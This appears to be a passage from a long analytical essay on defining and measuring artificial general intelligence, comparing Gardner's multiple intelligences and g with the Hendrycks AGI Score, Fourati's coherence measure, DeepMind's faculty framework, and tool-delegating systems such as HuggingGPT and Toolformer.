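The calculation does not show what *g* is. Waterhouse (2006), in *Multiple Intelligences, the Mozart Effect, and Emotional Intelligence*, mentions proposals that *g* is the overall efficiency of the brain, close connections among a set of mental skills, or working memory, which holds and rearranges information for a short time. Davis and colleagues suggest less flattering possibilities, such as speed, a capacity to follow instructions, or the motivation to do well at an artificial task. The difference matters to someone building a machine, because working memory would be a component they could include or leave out, whereas close connections among skills would depend on how the whole system fits together.

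### Tests of the theory

The psychologist Beth Visser tested Gardner's theory directly, first in a thesis and then in a 2006 article with Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon. In *Beyond g*, Visser gave 200 people two tests for each of the eight intelligences and a separate measure of general cognitive ability. Scores tended to correlate positively across the tests (a positive manifold) and showed a large general factor, whereas independent intelligences should have produced little correlation between domains. Every purely cognitive test correlated significantly with general ability, but the musical and bodily-kinesthetic tests and one of the two intrapersonal measures did not.

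"Significantly" is a weak word here, because a correlation of only about 0.14 passes the usual threshold in a sample of 200. The large general factor is better evidence. RIOT IQ's *The g Factor vs Gardner's Multiple Intelligences* puts the typical correlations between Gardner's domains in the 2006 article at 0.3 to 0.6. RIOT IQ is a company with an interest in IQ tests, and it is hard to see how that range could include the musical and bodily tests. Even if the range is right for the others, two tests with a correlation of 0.3 share 9% of their variation, and two with a correlation of 0.6 share 36%. Gardner claims only that the intelligences are "relatively" independent, and people can still disagree about whether correlations of this size contradict that.

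Gardner usually answers that such studies use the wrong tests. Most evidence for *g* comes from oral questions and paper-and-pencil tests, which may reward language and logic whatever they are supposed to measure. Gardner and Moran want "intelligence-fair" assessments, in which a tester would judge bodily intelligence from movement and interpersonal intelligence from dealings with other people. This demand is reasonable, but Visser had partly met it by including nonverbal measures for most domains. One of the two tests that depended most on general ability was a classification task for the naturalist intelligence. Gardner could reply that the task measured reasoning more than skill at observing nature, but he would then need to offer a better one.

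Waterhouse criticized the theory more broadly. She found no published study that validated it, and quoted Gardner and a co-author, who admitted in 2000 that there was "little hard evidence" for it. Gardner had written in 1999 that his theory required language to use different neural mechanisms from spatial or social thinking. Waterhouse also cited research in which language and music shared pathways, and a genetic study which found that most of the genes behind differences in mathematical ability also affect reading and *g*.

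In their reply, Gardner and Moran compared the theory to evolution and plate tectonics, which scientists accepted because many kinds of evidence accumulated, not because of one experiment. The comparison is fair about the kind of evidence involved, but it is less persuasive because they added that correlations between the intelligences might simply reflect how a person's intelligences interact. If low correlations support the theory and high ones are compatible with it, correlations can't test it. Davis and colleagues do better, because they say it would count against the theory if components of one intelligence, such as rhythm and melody, correlated no more closely with each other than with components of another.

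Gardner's position has also shifted. In 1999, according to Waterhouse, he called his theory "incompatible with 'g'", while the 2011 chapter says he never denied that *g* exists or is useful for some purposes. In his 2025 essay, Gardner welcomes a review by the neuroscientist Miriam Hauptman and colleagues, and concludes from it that important tasks are not necessarily linked to specific neural substrates. The review also describes circuits for general reasoning that work across domains. Gardner counts these as logical-mathematical intelligence and says they are not key to the other seven. That looks like a change of label, since reasoning that works across domains is much of what his critics mean by *g*. On the evidence so far, human abilities are neither a single ability nor eight separate ones, and the cognitive ones overlap more than Gardner suggests. His list still works as a checklist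 for breadth, because it includes social and bodily abilities that definitions of AGI often omit.

### Dinner for ten

Davis and colleagues use cooking to show how intelligences combine, and see no need for a separate "cooking intelligence" because the existing ones cover the work. Their example adapts easily to a composite system, such as a language model that has to host a dinner for ten people and can call on a calculator, an image model, a music model, a program that identifies plants, and the controller of a kitchen robot.

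The linguistic work needs no tool. The language model reads the recipe and writes the invitations itself.

The logical-mathematical part of the task is scaling the recipe for ten guests. The recipe serves four and takes 300 grams of rice. The model works out that ten guests need two and a half times the recipe, and the calculator multiplies 300 by 2.5 to get 750. Gardner's definition also covers equations and abstract problems, so the calculator supplies only part of this intelligence. Equation solvers and proof checkers could do more of the work, but some part of the system still has to turn a situation into a problem that they accept.

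An image model can draw a convincing picture of a table laid for dinner without showing spatial intelligence. For example, it may put ten chairs around a table that has room for six. Gardner separates spatial intelligence from vision, so a floor-planning program that calculates distances would be a better tool for spatial reasoning, even if it never produced a picture.

A language model can delegate songwriting to a music model. This covers the productive part of musical intelligence, but Gardner also includes remembering patterns of sound and making sense of them. If the language model receives only the name of the audio file, the system may have no way to detect that a song is too mournful for the occasion. The developers would have to add a model that takes audio as input.

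Chopping the onions with a robot controller draws on bodily-kinesthetic intelligence. Gardner's list requires more here than DeepMind's levels, which treat physical tasks as a bonus. The example also raises the boundary problem again, because bodily-kinesthetic intelligence is the ability to use one's *own* body, and a rented robot arm may not count as part of the system's body. Keinanen (2025), in *AI and Kinesthetic Intelligence*, asks whether the other seven intelligences could exist without a body. If they could not, adding an arm to a finished language model would be too late to give it those intelligences.

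Naturalist intelligence is probably the easiest of Gardner's intelligences to delegate to a separate tool. A program that sorts photographs of plants can tell parsley from hemlock without any information about which is safe to eat.

Interpersonal intelligence is harder to delegate. Suppose a guest accepts an invitation in a single curt line. She might be busy, offended or ill. A program that classifies tone could help, and a database might show that she has quarrelled with another guest. But something still has to combine these clues, decide what she probably wants and perhaps ask her a tactful question. The only obvious tool for this is another language model, and then the question is whether that model understands people.

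There is no obvious tool for intrapersonal intelligence either. A machine probably doesn't have moods to understand, but it can have goals, plans and limits. If the robot has dropped four of the last ten plates it carried, the system has to check the log, recognise that the robot should not serve the soup, and ask a person to do it. A developer can write a program to monitor for failures she expects, but whichever part runs the whole system has to judge the unexpected ones.

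So five of the eight intelligences could come at least partly from specialist tools and a sixth from the language model, while two have no ready source. Gardner's writing gives mixed guidance on whether the borrowed ones count. Gardner and Moran distinguish an intelligence, which is an individual's capacity, from a skill, which is a performance that includes support from the surroundings. By that distinction, a calculator gives the language model a skill rather than an intelligence. Yet in the same article they say they "refashioned the concept of intelligences" to include what the cultural and social environment contributes to a performance, and a calculator is a contribution of that kind. The first reading fits better with the definition of an intelligence as a potential, because a potential should not disappear when someone takes the calculator away.

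### Specialists and their coordinator

If the intelligences are largely independent, a system built from specialized models resembles Gardner's picture of a mind very closely, in some ways more closely than a brain does. Disconnecting the music model stops the system from composing but leaves its arithmetic unaffected, while a stroke usually separates abilities less cleanly. Someone who accepts Gardner's theory therefore can't dismiss such a system merely because its abilities come from separate models.

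If a general factor contributes to human intelligence, the resemblance between a person and a machine built from specialist programs is misleading. Something shared, whether working memory or close connections among skills, would help people across all eight domains and with tasks that fall between them. Adding a specialist program to the machine may add only what that program can do. In Visser's results, the naturalist classification task was one of the two tests most closely tied to general ability, yet classifying plants is among the easiest jobs to hand to a separate program.

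The contrast has a limit, because *g* describes differences between people, and no one has found it as a component of the brain. A positive manifold across many AI systems, meaning that their scores on different tests were positively correlated, would not show that each system contained a shared resource. The correlations might arise because rich developers can afford better parts of every kind.

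In the dinner example, any generality would have to come mainly from the language model that coordinates the others, as one does in HuggingGPT and similar systems. Gardner doubted that the human mind has a coordinator, which he called a "central intelligences agency", and Davis and colleagues give two reasons for his doubts. An executive that directs the intelligences would presumably need something to direct it, and so on without end. Many teams and companies also work well without anyone in overall charge. But brain research links planning and self-control to the frontal lobes, and Gardner came to treat these executive functions as part of intrapersonal intelligence. In this version, the planner is one member of a decentralised group, and its position gives it no authority over the others.

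Waterhouse argued that the agency and *g* are probably the same thing, because studies tie *g* to working memory and working memory to the frontal lobes. Each link is a correlation, and together they are far from enough to show that the two are identical. Gardner's *Article on Intelligence Ignores MI Theory* approvingly describes an article that distinguishes the two and treats executive functioning as an "executive committee" of largely independent processes.

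Gardner's solution is awkward for a composite system because it assigns the decision of when to use a tool, and which one, to intrapersonal intelligence, one of the two intelligences for which a builder has no obvious tool. Morris and colleagues made a similar point when they asked for tests of whether a system knows when it needs help. A coordinator also has to combine what the specialists return, and Gardner's list may not cover that. In *The Fate of our Species in an AI-Infused Planet*, an essay on AI and his own life, Gardner (2026) says that his theory was of little use when he wrote his scholarly autobiography. He decided that his real strength was synthesis, meaning reading widely and putting the results together in ways that make sense. Synthesis is not one of the eight intelligences, and he found almost no rigorous research on it.

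### Gardner on AI

Gardner's comments on AI since 2023 are mostly about what people should still learn and do. The Harvard Gazette (2025) reported that he told an audience AI had made him rethink some of his ideas about essential cognitive abilities. In his 2025 essay, Gardner reasons that if language models surpass everyone at logical computation, that ability will matter less for human survival and success, while other intelligences may become more valuable. In an August 2026 interview, published by Hess (2026) in *Howard Gardner*, he predicts that AI will make cognitive tasks "optional".

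Gardner's 2026 essay treats the arrival of AGI as a very real likelihood and describes AGI as computational systems that are smarter than human beings, and perhaps smarter than all of them together. He does not go through his eight intelligences to explain in what respect these systems would be smarter. This is odd, since he made "smart at what?" a standard question in education, although in *Multiple Intelligences* Gardner (2023) had already admitted to calling people simply "intelligent" or "smart". He also insists that people cannot and should not hand over their social, ethical and moral lives to any artificial entity, however wise it seems. The "should not" would hold even if a machine had excellent interpersonal intelligence, so it is a view about responsibility rather than a further ability that a machine must have.

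### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel extend Gardner's doubts about a single human intelligence to machines. They reject the "linear model", which places every intelligent being on one scale and has AI moving up it from narrow to human-level to superhuman. Like Legg and Hutter, they define general intelligence by the range of goals and environments in which a system can succeed. Legg and Hutter combined performance across all environments into one number, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that no choice of weights is better than all the others.

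The difficulty appears even with only two abilities. Suppose system A scores 90 for mathematics and 40 for understanding people, while system B scores 60 for both. With equal weights, A wins by 65 to 60. If understanding people counts double, A's average falls to about 57 and B wins. With thousands of kinds of task, there are far more ways to set the weights, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel see no neutral way to divide up the tasks. Using humans as the standard does not solve this, in their view, because people also have an arbitrary set of strengths, learning languages easily but being bad at abstract logic.

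They call a mind "familiar" to the extent that it resembles ours, and expect AI to be "strange", with superhuman and subhuman abilities mixed in patterns that no person shows. Scores from 2025 fit this description. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. They based this profile on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model rather than Gardner's list, and left out physical abilities.

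Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite Gardner for the claim that different intellectual skills correlate poorly in people, but Visser's results contradict this for cognitive skills. Their argument doesn't depend on that claim, however. Human abilities might correlate because of shared genes, shared schooling or a shared working memory, and there would be no reason to expect the same pattern in a machine built differently. They make the same point about IQ tests, which at best indicate wider abilities only in humans.

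Their argument rules out only a ranking of all systems that doesn't depend on someone's choice of what matters. Some pairs of systems still have a clear order, because a system that does better than another at every task comes out ahead whatever the weights. A definition of AGI can also still set a minimum for each ability on a list, provided whoever writes it admits that they chose the list.

Failure or success on one kind of test gives testers poor evidence of a system's general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss image classifiers that make mistakes no person would make, such as confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle. Critics have treated such errors as proof that the system has no real intelligence, but nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence because they fall for optical illusions. Success is especially weak evidence of wide ability when a tool has supplied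 it. If a schoolchild multiplies five-digit numbers without a mistake, her teacher can reasonably expect her to cope with fractions, but the same score from a language model with a calculator doesn't justify that expectation.

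## Two cognitive test batteries and their rules on tools

If a tool can raise a score without broadening the ability behind it, a tester can either remove the tool or also give it to the people the machine is compared with. The two most detailed attempts to define AGI by a profile of human abilities differ on this. Hendrycks and colleagues (October 2025) turn tools off for several tests where a tool would hide a weakness. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (March 2026) recommends testing the whole system with its tools attached.

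### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model and the AGI Score

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that can equal or surpass the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They score this using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human intelligence, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The model draws on about a century of factor analysis, the method that also produced *g*. It has three layers, with the general factor at the top, broad abilities such as solving unfamiliar problems or processing sound in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities such as memory span at the bottom. It therefore includes both the *g* that Gardner plays down and the separate abilities that cannot be seen in a single IQ score. Most major intelligence tests now follow the model, although some psychologists dispute parts of it.

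The battery tests ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points, and Hendrycks and colleagues call the total out of 100 the AGI Score. They don't give reasoning extra weight, even though reasoning tests predict people's results on other mental tests well, because that correlation may not hold for machines. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Ability | Sample task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Rule on tools |
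|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | define a positive externality | 8 | 9 | off for common sense, on for current affairs |
| Reading and writing | find the typos in a long document | 6 | 10 | no rule |
| Mathematics | multiply 2,405 by 61 | 4 | 10 | off for arithmetic |
| On-the-spot reasoning | work out the rule behind a pattern of shapes | 0 | 7 | no rule |
| Working memory | put the nonsense words from a short list in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 | off for text |
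| Long-term memory storage | recall a phone number from two days ago | 0 | 0 | off |
| Long-term memory retrieval | list uses for a pencil in a minute | 4 | 4 | off for the test of invented facts |
| Visual processing | find a path through a maze | 0 | 4 | no rule |
| Auditory processing | transcribe speech in a noisy room | 0 | 6 | no rule |
| Speed | pick the larger of two numbers at once | 3 | 3 | no rule |
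| **Total** | | **27** | **57** | |

The scoring is coarse. A system earns both points for science by getting the top grade on American Advanced Placement exams in two of physics, chemistry and biology. On the pattern puzzles, a system gets no marks below the human median, half marks between the median and the 90th percentile, and full marks above that. The battery specifies tasks but has no fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a system with the best tests available at the time. The 57% comes from one team's grading of one model, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other graders may arrive at different totals.

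### Capability contortions

GPT-5 scores zero for long-term memory storage, yet it is more useful than a person who forgets everything overnight. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute this to "capability contortions", in which a strong ability or a tool compensates for a missing ability, and they describe two of them.

In the first, a model relies on working memory instead of long-term memory. A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once, and developers now often paste in all the code of a large program. The model can then answer questions as if it had worked on the program for months, but it has stored nothing and needs the same text again next time. The method takes a lot of computation because the standard network design compares each word with every earlier one, so doubling the text roughly quadruples the comparisons. Too much text can also overload the model's attention.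 Hendrycks and colleagues expect the method to fail on work that builds on days or weeks of experience.

The second contortion is retrieval, which hides two weaknesses. First, a network can't reliably recall facts it learned in training, and it often makes up an answer instead (hallucination). Looking the fact up avoids this problem but doesn't fix it. Second, the network has nowhere to store its own experiences, such as what a client asked for last Tuesday. A developer can build a database of past conversations, but Hendrycks and colleagues don't consider fetching facts from a database a substitute for the "holistic, integrated memory" that learning requires.

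They worry that people who mistake these workarounds for real breadth will misjudge when AGI will arrive. The worry is reasonable, because a system that does well on every job that fits in its context window may fail on longer ones.

### Which tests switch tools off

The appendices set the rules on tools for each test. Examiners disable external tools for common sense, arithmetic, working memory for text, every test of long-term storage, and the test for hallucinations. To pass the hallucination test, the system must have a hallucination rate below 5% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

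The storage tests also have to take place in a new session, so the system can't rely on a long context window. After 48 hours' or a week's worth of other experiences, it has to reproduce a limerick, name a face, summarize a 3,000-word story or keep using the Oxford comma for a user who once asked for it. Psychologists who test human memory don't allow notes either, so the same rule applies to machines and people.

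Elsewhere the rules are incomplete. They ban tools for arithmetic but not for algebra, geometry, probability or calculus, which together carry 8 of the 10 points for mathematics. A weak model with a good equation solver could earn some of those points. One of the planning tests uses BlocksWorld, a family of puzzles about restacking blocks, which ordinary planning programs solved long before language models existed. Hendrycks and colleagues would presumably object to a system that passed by calling one of those programs, given their argument about contortions, but the appendices don't forbid it.

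Current affairs is the only test that explicitly allows search, presumably because a model's training ends before the most recent events. But a well-educated adult knows who the president is because she heard it and remembered it, and GPT-5 lacks the ability to store new information. Search therefore makes up for missing memory here, just as it would in the tests that forbid it. The exception affects only one point, but it shows that the battery doesn't apply its own principle consistently.

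### What the rules do to GPT-5's total

Suppose an examiner let GPT-5 keep a searchable record of its conversations and look facts up on the web. If that earned full marks for memory storage, GPT-5 would gain 10 points, and if it also earned full marks for avoiding hallucinations, it would gain 4 more:

57 + 10 + 4 = 71.

This is an upper limit. A system could easily recover a phone number from a file of notes, but some storage tests require matching a voice to a name or redrawing a circuit diagram, which takes more than saved text. A model with a search engine can also misread what it finds.

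Even at 71 points, GPT-5 would be 29 short. It would still lack 6 points for visual processing, 4 for auditory processing, 7 for speed, 6 for working memory that involves images or sound, and 6 for reasoning, fluency and culture. So the ban on tools accounts for at most 14 of the 43 points GPT-5 failed to earn, or about a third, and lifting it would not make GPT-5 an AGI by this definition.

Hendrycks and colleagues ran GPT-5 in "Auto" mode, so its 57 points may include the work of more than one model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it described a system with a router that sends each question to either a fast model or a slower model that reasons at length.

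GPT-5's total of 57 includes 2 points for generating images or video, 4 for recognizing speech and 2 for its voice. Hendrycks and colleagues don't name the models that earned these points, but the GPT-5 that OpenAI sold to developers took in text and images and produced only text, so other, specialist OpenAI models very probably earned them. If so, the language model's own total would be 57 − 8 = 49. An examiner could thus give much the same product 49 points if she counted neither the specialist models nor the memory tools, 57 if she counted only the specialist models, and as much as 71 if she counted both.

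### An average that punishes gaps

Adding up points lets a high mark in one ability make up for a zero in another. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a system with a total of 90% and no long-term memory would still have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, goes further and replaces the ordinary average with a generalized mean:

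*M*(*p*) = (Σ *s*(*i*)^*p* / *n*)^(1/*p*), summed over the *n* abilities.

Here *s*(*i*) is the score for ability *i*, and *p* controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. At *p* = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0 it approaches the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of the *n* scores. At *p* = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even further. Two abilities with scores of 100 and 25 have an average of 62.5, a geometric mean of 50 and a harmonic mean of 40. If the weaker score falls to zero, the average is still 50, but the other two means fall to zero.

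Because no single value of *p* is obviously right, Fourati averages *M*(*p*) over all values from −1 to 1. The results below use a total of 58% for GPT-5, one point above Hendrycks and colleagues' current figure.

| Model | *p* = 1 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0 | *p* = −0.5 | *p* = −1 | Averaged over *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

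A true geometric mean is zero whenever any score is zero, but GPT-5's row has 16% in the middle because Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number to keep the formula from breaking down. The published figures fit a floor of one-millionth of full marks. With a floor of 1%, the same profile would get about 39% at *p* = 0 and about 36% overall. No test measures an ability to within a millionth, so the headline figure of 24% depends partly on an arbitrary choice.

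Fourati offers some outside support for the measure. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, variants of GPT-5 scored between about 10% and 18%, which is closer to GPT-5's 24% than to its 58%. GPT-4's 7% is close to the 6% it scored on a hard reasoning test. But these are only two comparisons, and a model could score low on difficult puzzles for reasons unrelated to an uneven profile.

The measure is also surprisingly harsh when applied to humans. A profile with full marks on nine abilities and zero on the tenth averages 90%, but gets about 38% from this formula. A brilliant scholar who has been deaf from birth would have a profile rather like that, and hardly anyone would conclude that her intelligence is 38% general. Her case is also a reason not to require 100% on the original battery for general intelligence. A perfect score may be good evidence that a machine is an AGI, even if some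 possible AGIs would not achieve one.

Still, Fourati is right that a total can hide a crippling gap, and the formula makes the rule on tools far more important. Fourati simulated an imaginary successor to GPT-5, unrelated to the later GPT-6 Astra, by raising memory storage from 0% to 30% and changing nothing else. The ordinary average rises by only 3 points, but the coherence measure more than doubles, to about 55%. If the examiner counted a database as memory and awarded the full 14 points, GPT-5's AGI Score would rise from 57% to 71%, and its coherence measure from about a quarter to about two-thirds.

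### Written steps, adapters and packs

The battery forbids retrieval in several tests but allows chain of thought, and it is unclear why. A model that writes out intermediate steps uses its strength in writing to make up for a weakness in reasoning, which fits the description of a capability contortion. GPT-5 in Auto mode probably did this on some of the tests.

The model writes the steps of a chain of thought itself, whereas retrieval brings in text from outside, but this doesn't fully justify treating them differently. A model that keeps a diary and reads it two days later is also using its own text, and a ban on external tools seems to exclude the diary. Computing power doesn't distinguish them either, because retrieval, long contexts and long chains of thought all use it.

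In the working-memory test, the system starts with the list 10, 20, 30, adds 40 and reverses the result. A psychologist giving this test to a person would not let them write the list down after each step, because they would then no longer be relying on working memory. The battery does not allow external tools in this test, but it has no rule against the system writing out the steps.

The rule is easier to defend as a method of diagnosis. To find out whether a network can recall facts, an examiner has to stop it from looking them up, just as an optician has to take off a patient's glasses to test her unaided sight. Such a test doesn't show whether a person can see with glasses, or whether a system can remember with a database. Its diagnostic value also doesn't justify using the result to define AGI, because calling a system AGI is a claim about the whole system.

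A second objection is that the battery assumes a mind can't be made up of separate individuals. In Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, members of a species called the tines are each about as clever as a wolf, but four or five of them exchanging thoughts by sound make up a person. If someone built an artificial pack of this kind, an examiner who separated its members before the test would find no general intelligence, even though the intact pack had a mind.

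That would be a mistake, but the battery doesn't require it. The rules remove external tools, and an examiner could count every member of the pack as internal. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a long-term memory could be a module that continually adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that training sets. Their example is a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter, which leaves the original weights alone and adds a small correction to them. A block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights contains about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA corrects it with the product of two thin tables, one of 4,096 by 8 and the other of 8 by 4,096. The tables contain 65,536 numbers in total, 1/256 as many as the block, so a developer can train them with little computation and remove them later.

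A removable part is therefore acceptable, at least if it works by changing the weights. The paper does not define "external". Its appendices give internet search as an example but leave open whether the ban covers a built-in feature that saves notes about a user between conversations.

An adapter and a database still differ, as one of the battery's tests shows. A user mentions that she now weighs 160 pounds rather than 155. A week later she asks for her body mass index, which depends on weight and height. A database helps only if the software looks up her weight, although her question doesn't mention it. An adapter trained on the new figure might use it without a search, as a friend would. But a good database might pass the test, and a badly trained adapter might fail it. The test measures whether a system uses new information where it matters, which is most of what people want from an integrated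 memory, and an examiner could run it without banning any mechanism.

### DeepMind's ten faculties

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Legg and others, takes almost that approach to memory. It points out that terms such as "short-term memory" describe mechanisms in the human brain that an AI system may not share, and proposes measuring how well a system keeps track of information over time, however it does so. A harness that saved and reloaded notes could therefore earn credit for memory.

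Their framework lists eight basic faculties and two that combine the others.

| Faculty | What the system has to do |
|---|---|
| Perception | take in and process images, sound and text |
| Generation | produce text, speech and actions, including tool calls |
| Attention | focus on what matters and still notice the unexpected |
| Learning | gain knowledge and skills from experience or instruction |
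| Memory | store information and retrieve it later |
| Reasoning | draw valid conclusions |
| Metacognition | know and monitor its own thinking |
| Executive functions | plan, hold back impulses and change approach |
| Problem solving (composite) | find solutions in particular fields |
| Social cognition (composite) | interpret social situations and respond suitably |

Unlike the earlier battery, this one treats attention, metacognition and executive functions as separate faculties. It leaves out speed, which depends partly on hardware and networks, but the researchers want testers to record it separately. It also distinguishes learning from memory, so a system that recalls everything it knows but can't replace an outdated fact fails at learning. The researchers say that many current systems learn only during training or from text in their context, and that a robust system should keep what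 it learns.

Delegation to a tool falls under more than one faculty. Tool use is a form of generation, which covers only how well a system carries out an action, while other faculties cover the choice of action. When a language model has to multiply 48,271 by 9,364, copying the digits correctly into the calculator is generation. Recognizing that it would probably get the product wrong unaided is metacognition, and fitting the calculator call into a longer plan is an executive function. On this account, tool use can prevent a tester from observing one faculty while clearly showing these three.

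The protocol for measuring a system has three stages:

1. Test it on a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should isolate one ability, vary in format and difficulty, and stay private so that no developer can train on them. An independent party should check both tasks and results.
2. Give the same tasks to a large sample of people, under the same conditions and with the same external tools. The sample should represent the adult population with at least an upper secondary education, the equivalent of finishing high school in the United States.
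3. Build a profile that shows what percentage of the people the system beats on each faculty.

Suppose 1,000 people take the tests. A system that beats 950 of them on nine faculties, but only 300 on social cognition, has a profile with nine values of 95% and one of 30%. The researchers would say the system has a significant cognitive weakness, because one value is below the human median. They do not combine the ten values into an overall score, so a strength in reasoning cannot make up for the weakness, and they do not need to choose a value of *p*. They also set no pass mark for AGI. Even a system at the 99th percentile on every faculty would need more scrutiny, because no sample of people shows everything people can do.

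### Testing the whole system

The researchers give three practical reasons for leaving the tools attached. Companies often don't disclose what is inside their products, the parts may be impossible to separate, and a model tested alone might behave very differently from the product. They add that being made of modules doesn't distinguish machines from people, since the human brain also has specialized systems. GPT-5's marks for voice and images illustrate the first two reasons, because an examiner testing the language model alone would have had to find out which parts of the product belonged to it.

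They acknowledge that the intelligence a tester attributes to a model will depend on the harness around it, which they compare to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system answers questions about historical events by searching the internet, the test measures its search ability rather than its memory. The researchers call such issues "thorny" and leave the decision about tools to whoever designs each test, but they require that people in the comparison group get the same tools as the machine.

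Giving people and the AI system the same tools makes the comparison fairer but doesn't solve the measurement problem. If both have a search engine, the history test becomes a search test for people as well. Almost everyone may then get almost everything right, and the percentiles will depend on small differences in typing and patience. Some tools also help one side more than the other. Most adults with a high-school education can't program, so a programming language would help a language model much more than it would help them. A tester could defend that result as a real difference in ability, but the difference would be in programming, even if the test was supposed to isolate another faculty.

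Hendrycks and colleagues can therefore report which ability is missing, but their total score may describe a system that nobody uses. The DeepMind protocol tests the system people do use, but may not show what produces its good scores. Running the affected tests with and without tools would provide both kinds of information, and the difference between the two scores would show how much of a result depends on parts that a developer could remove.

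### The Kaggle competition and the missing scores

DeepMind published its framework without a finished set of tests. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* profiles only three hypothetical systems and calls existing benchmarks insufficient, partly because many are public and developers may have trained models on them. To fill the worst gaps, Google DeepMind held a competition with Kaggle, a website for data-science contests. The paper's announcement asked entrants to design tests for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions or social cognition, and to try them on current models. It offered $200,000 in total: $10,000 for each of the two best entries in every category and four grand prizes of $25,000. Entries closed on April 16, 2026, and the organizers promised results for June 1.

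*Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), an account by one entrant in the executive-functions category, says the organizers' premise was that current benchmarks mix recall with reasoning, so nobody can tell whether a model has solved a new problem or matched it to something in its training data. There is little evidence about the outcome. *AI Model Wins $25,000 Prize in DeepMind Kaggle Competition* (2026), a brief machine-written summary from July, reports that a $25,000 prize was awarded and that some participants questioned the quality of the winning entry. The summary deserves little trust because it describes the winner as an AI model, although the competition was for tests. In any case, a prize for a well-designed test does not measure how close any system is to AGI.

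The older battery has no newer results either. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57% is thus the score of a model that OpenAI has since replaced several times, and it should not be quoted as the state of AI in late 2026. Newer models could probably earn some of the missing points, though the 4 points for avoiding hallucinations may be among the harder ones. *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a later OpenAI model that led on several important benchmarks but still had difficulty telling what it knew from what it did not.

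## HuggingGPT: a language model that passes tasks to specialist models

In *HuggingGPT*, Shen, Song and colleagues (2023) connected ChatGPT to the models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share trained networks, and presented the result as a step toward AGI. Their version of ChatGPT could only read and write text, so any work with pictures, sound or video had to go to another model. The delegation is easy to follow because the system records its plan, the models it used and what each of them returned.

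### One request in four stages

In one of the paper's examples, a user submits a photograph and asks what animal it shows and what the animal is doing. HuggingGPT handles the request in four stages.

1. Planning. The harness gives ChatGPT the request, a list of the available kinds of task and some worked examples. ChatGPT returns a list of jobs, with the input each one needs and any jobs that must finish first. Here it lists three: classify the image, answer the question "What is the animal doing?", and write a caption.
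2. Choosing models. For each job, the harness finds the models of the right type, ranks them by number of downloads, and shows ChatGPT descriptions of the most popular few. ChatGPT picks one.
3. Running them. Jobs that don't depend on each other run at the same time. The classifier gives "tiger" a score of 89%. The question-answering model, which scores each possible answer separately, gives "sitting" 83% and "laying down" 74%. The captioning model describes a striped zebra lying on a rock.
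4. Composing the answer. ChatGPT receives all these results and tells the user that the animal is a tiger and is lying down.

ChatGPT had no access to the photograph, so it resolved two conflicts using text alone. It followed the classifier on the animal. For the posture, it chose the second-highest-scoring answer because that one agreed with the caption. No specialist had given the complete answer. But if the classifier had been wrong with high confidence, ChatGPT would have had little chance of finding out.

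HuggingGPT also could not call another specialist after seeing a result, because it made its whole plan before any specialist ran. AutoGPT, another system of the time, chose each step after seeing the result of the previous one.

### How often the planning worked

Shen and colleagues tried three language models as the controller, the role ChatGPT plays in the example. Human experts judged the results on 130 requests.

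| Controller | Plans that could run | Sensible plans | Requests resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-13b | 51% | 32% | 7% |
| Vicuna-13b | 79% | 58% | 16% |
| GPT-3.5 | 91% | 78% | 63% |

More than a third of requests failed even with the best controller. The experts also found that GPT-3.5 made a sensible choice of model 84% of the time. If a request needs both a sensible plan (78%) and a sensible choice of model, and the two are independent, about 0.78 × 0.84 = 66% of requests should succeed. That is close to the 63% that did, which suggests that the controller's decisions caused most of the failures, although the paper does not trace individual failures to their causes.

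Planning was worse on 46 complex requests for which human annotators had written the correct plans. GPT-4 planned correctly for 41% of the requests whose jobs formed a simple sequence and 58% of those with a more complicated structure. GPT-3.5 did so for 18% and 21%. The scoring checked only the type of each job, so a plan that used the wrong file would still have counted as correct.

### Learning when to call a tool

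Shen and colleagues used instructions and examples in ChatGPT's input to make it delegate, rather than training it to do so. A month earlier, in *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) had described a way to train a model to delegate. They trained GPT-J, a fairly small open model, to use a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search engine, a translation system and a question-answering system.

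Ordinary text contains no tool calls to learn from, so the model wrote calls into existing documents at places where they might help. Software then ran the calls, and each one stayed in the training data only if its result made the model better at predicting the words that followed.

The measure of prediction is the loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the text that actually comes next. For a call at position *i*, it is:

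*L*(*z*) = −Σ *w*(*j* − *i*) · log *p*(*x*(*j*) | *z*, *x*(1), …, *x*(*j* − 1)), summed from *j* = *i* to the end of the text.

- *x*(*j*) is the *j*th token, a word or part of a word.
- *z* is extra text that the model receives first. It can be the call with its result, the call alone, or nothing.
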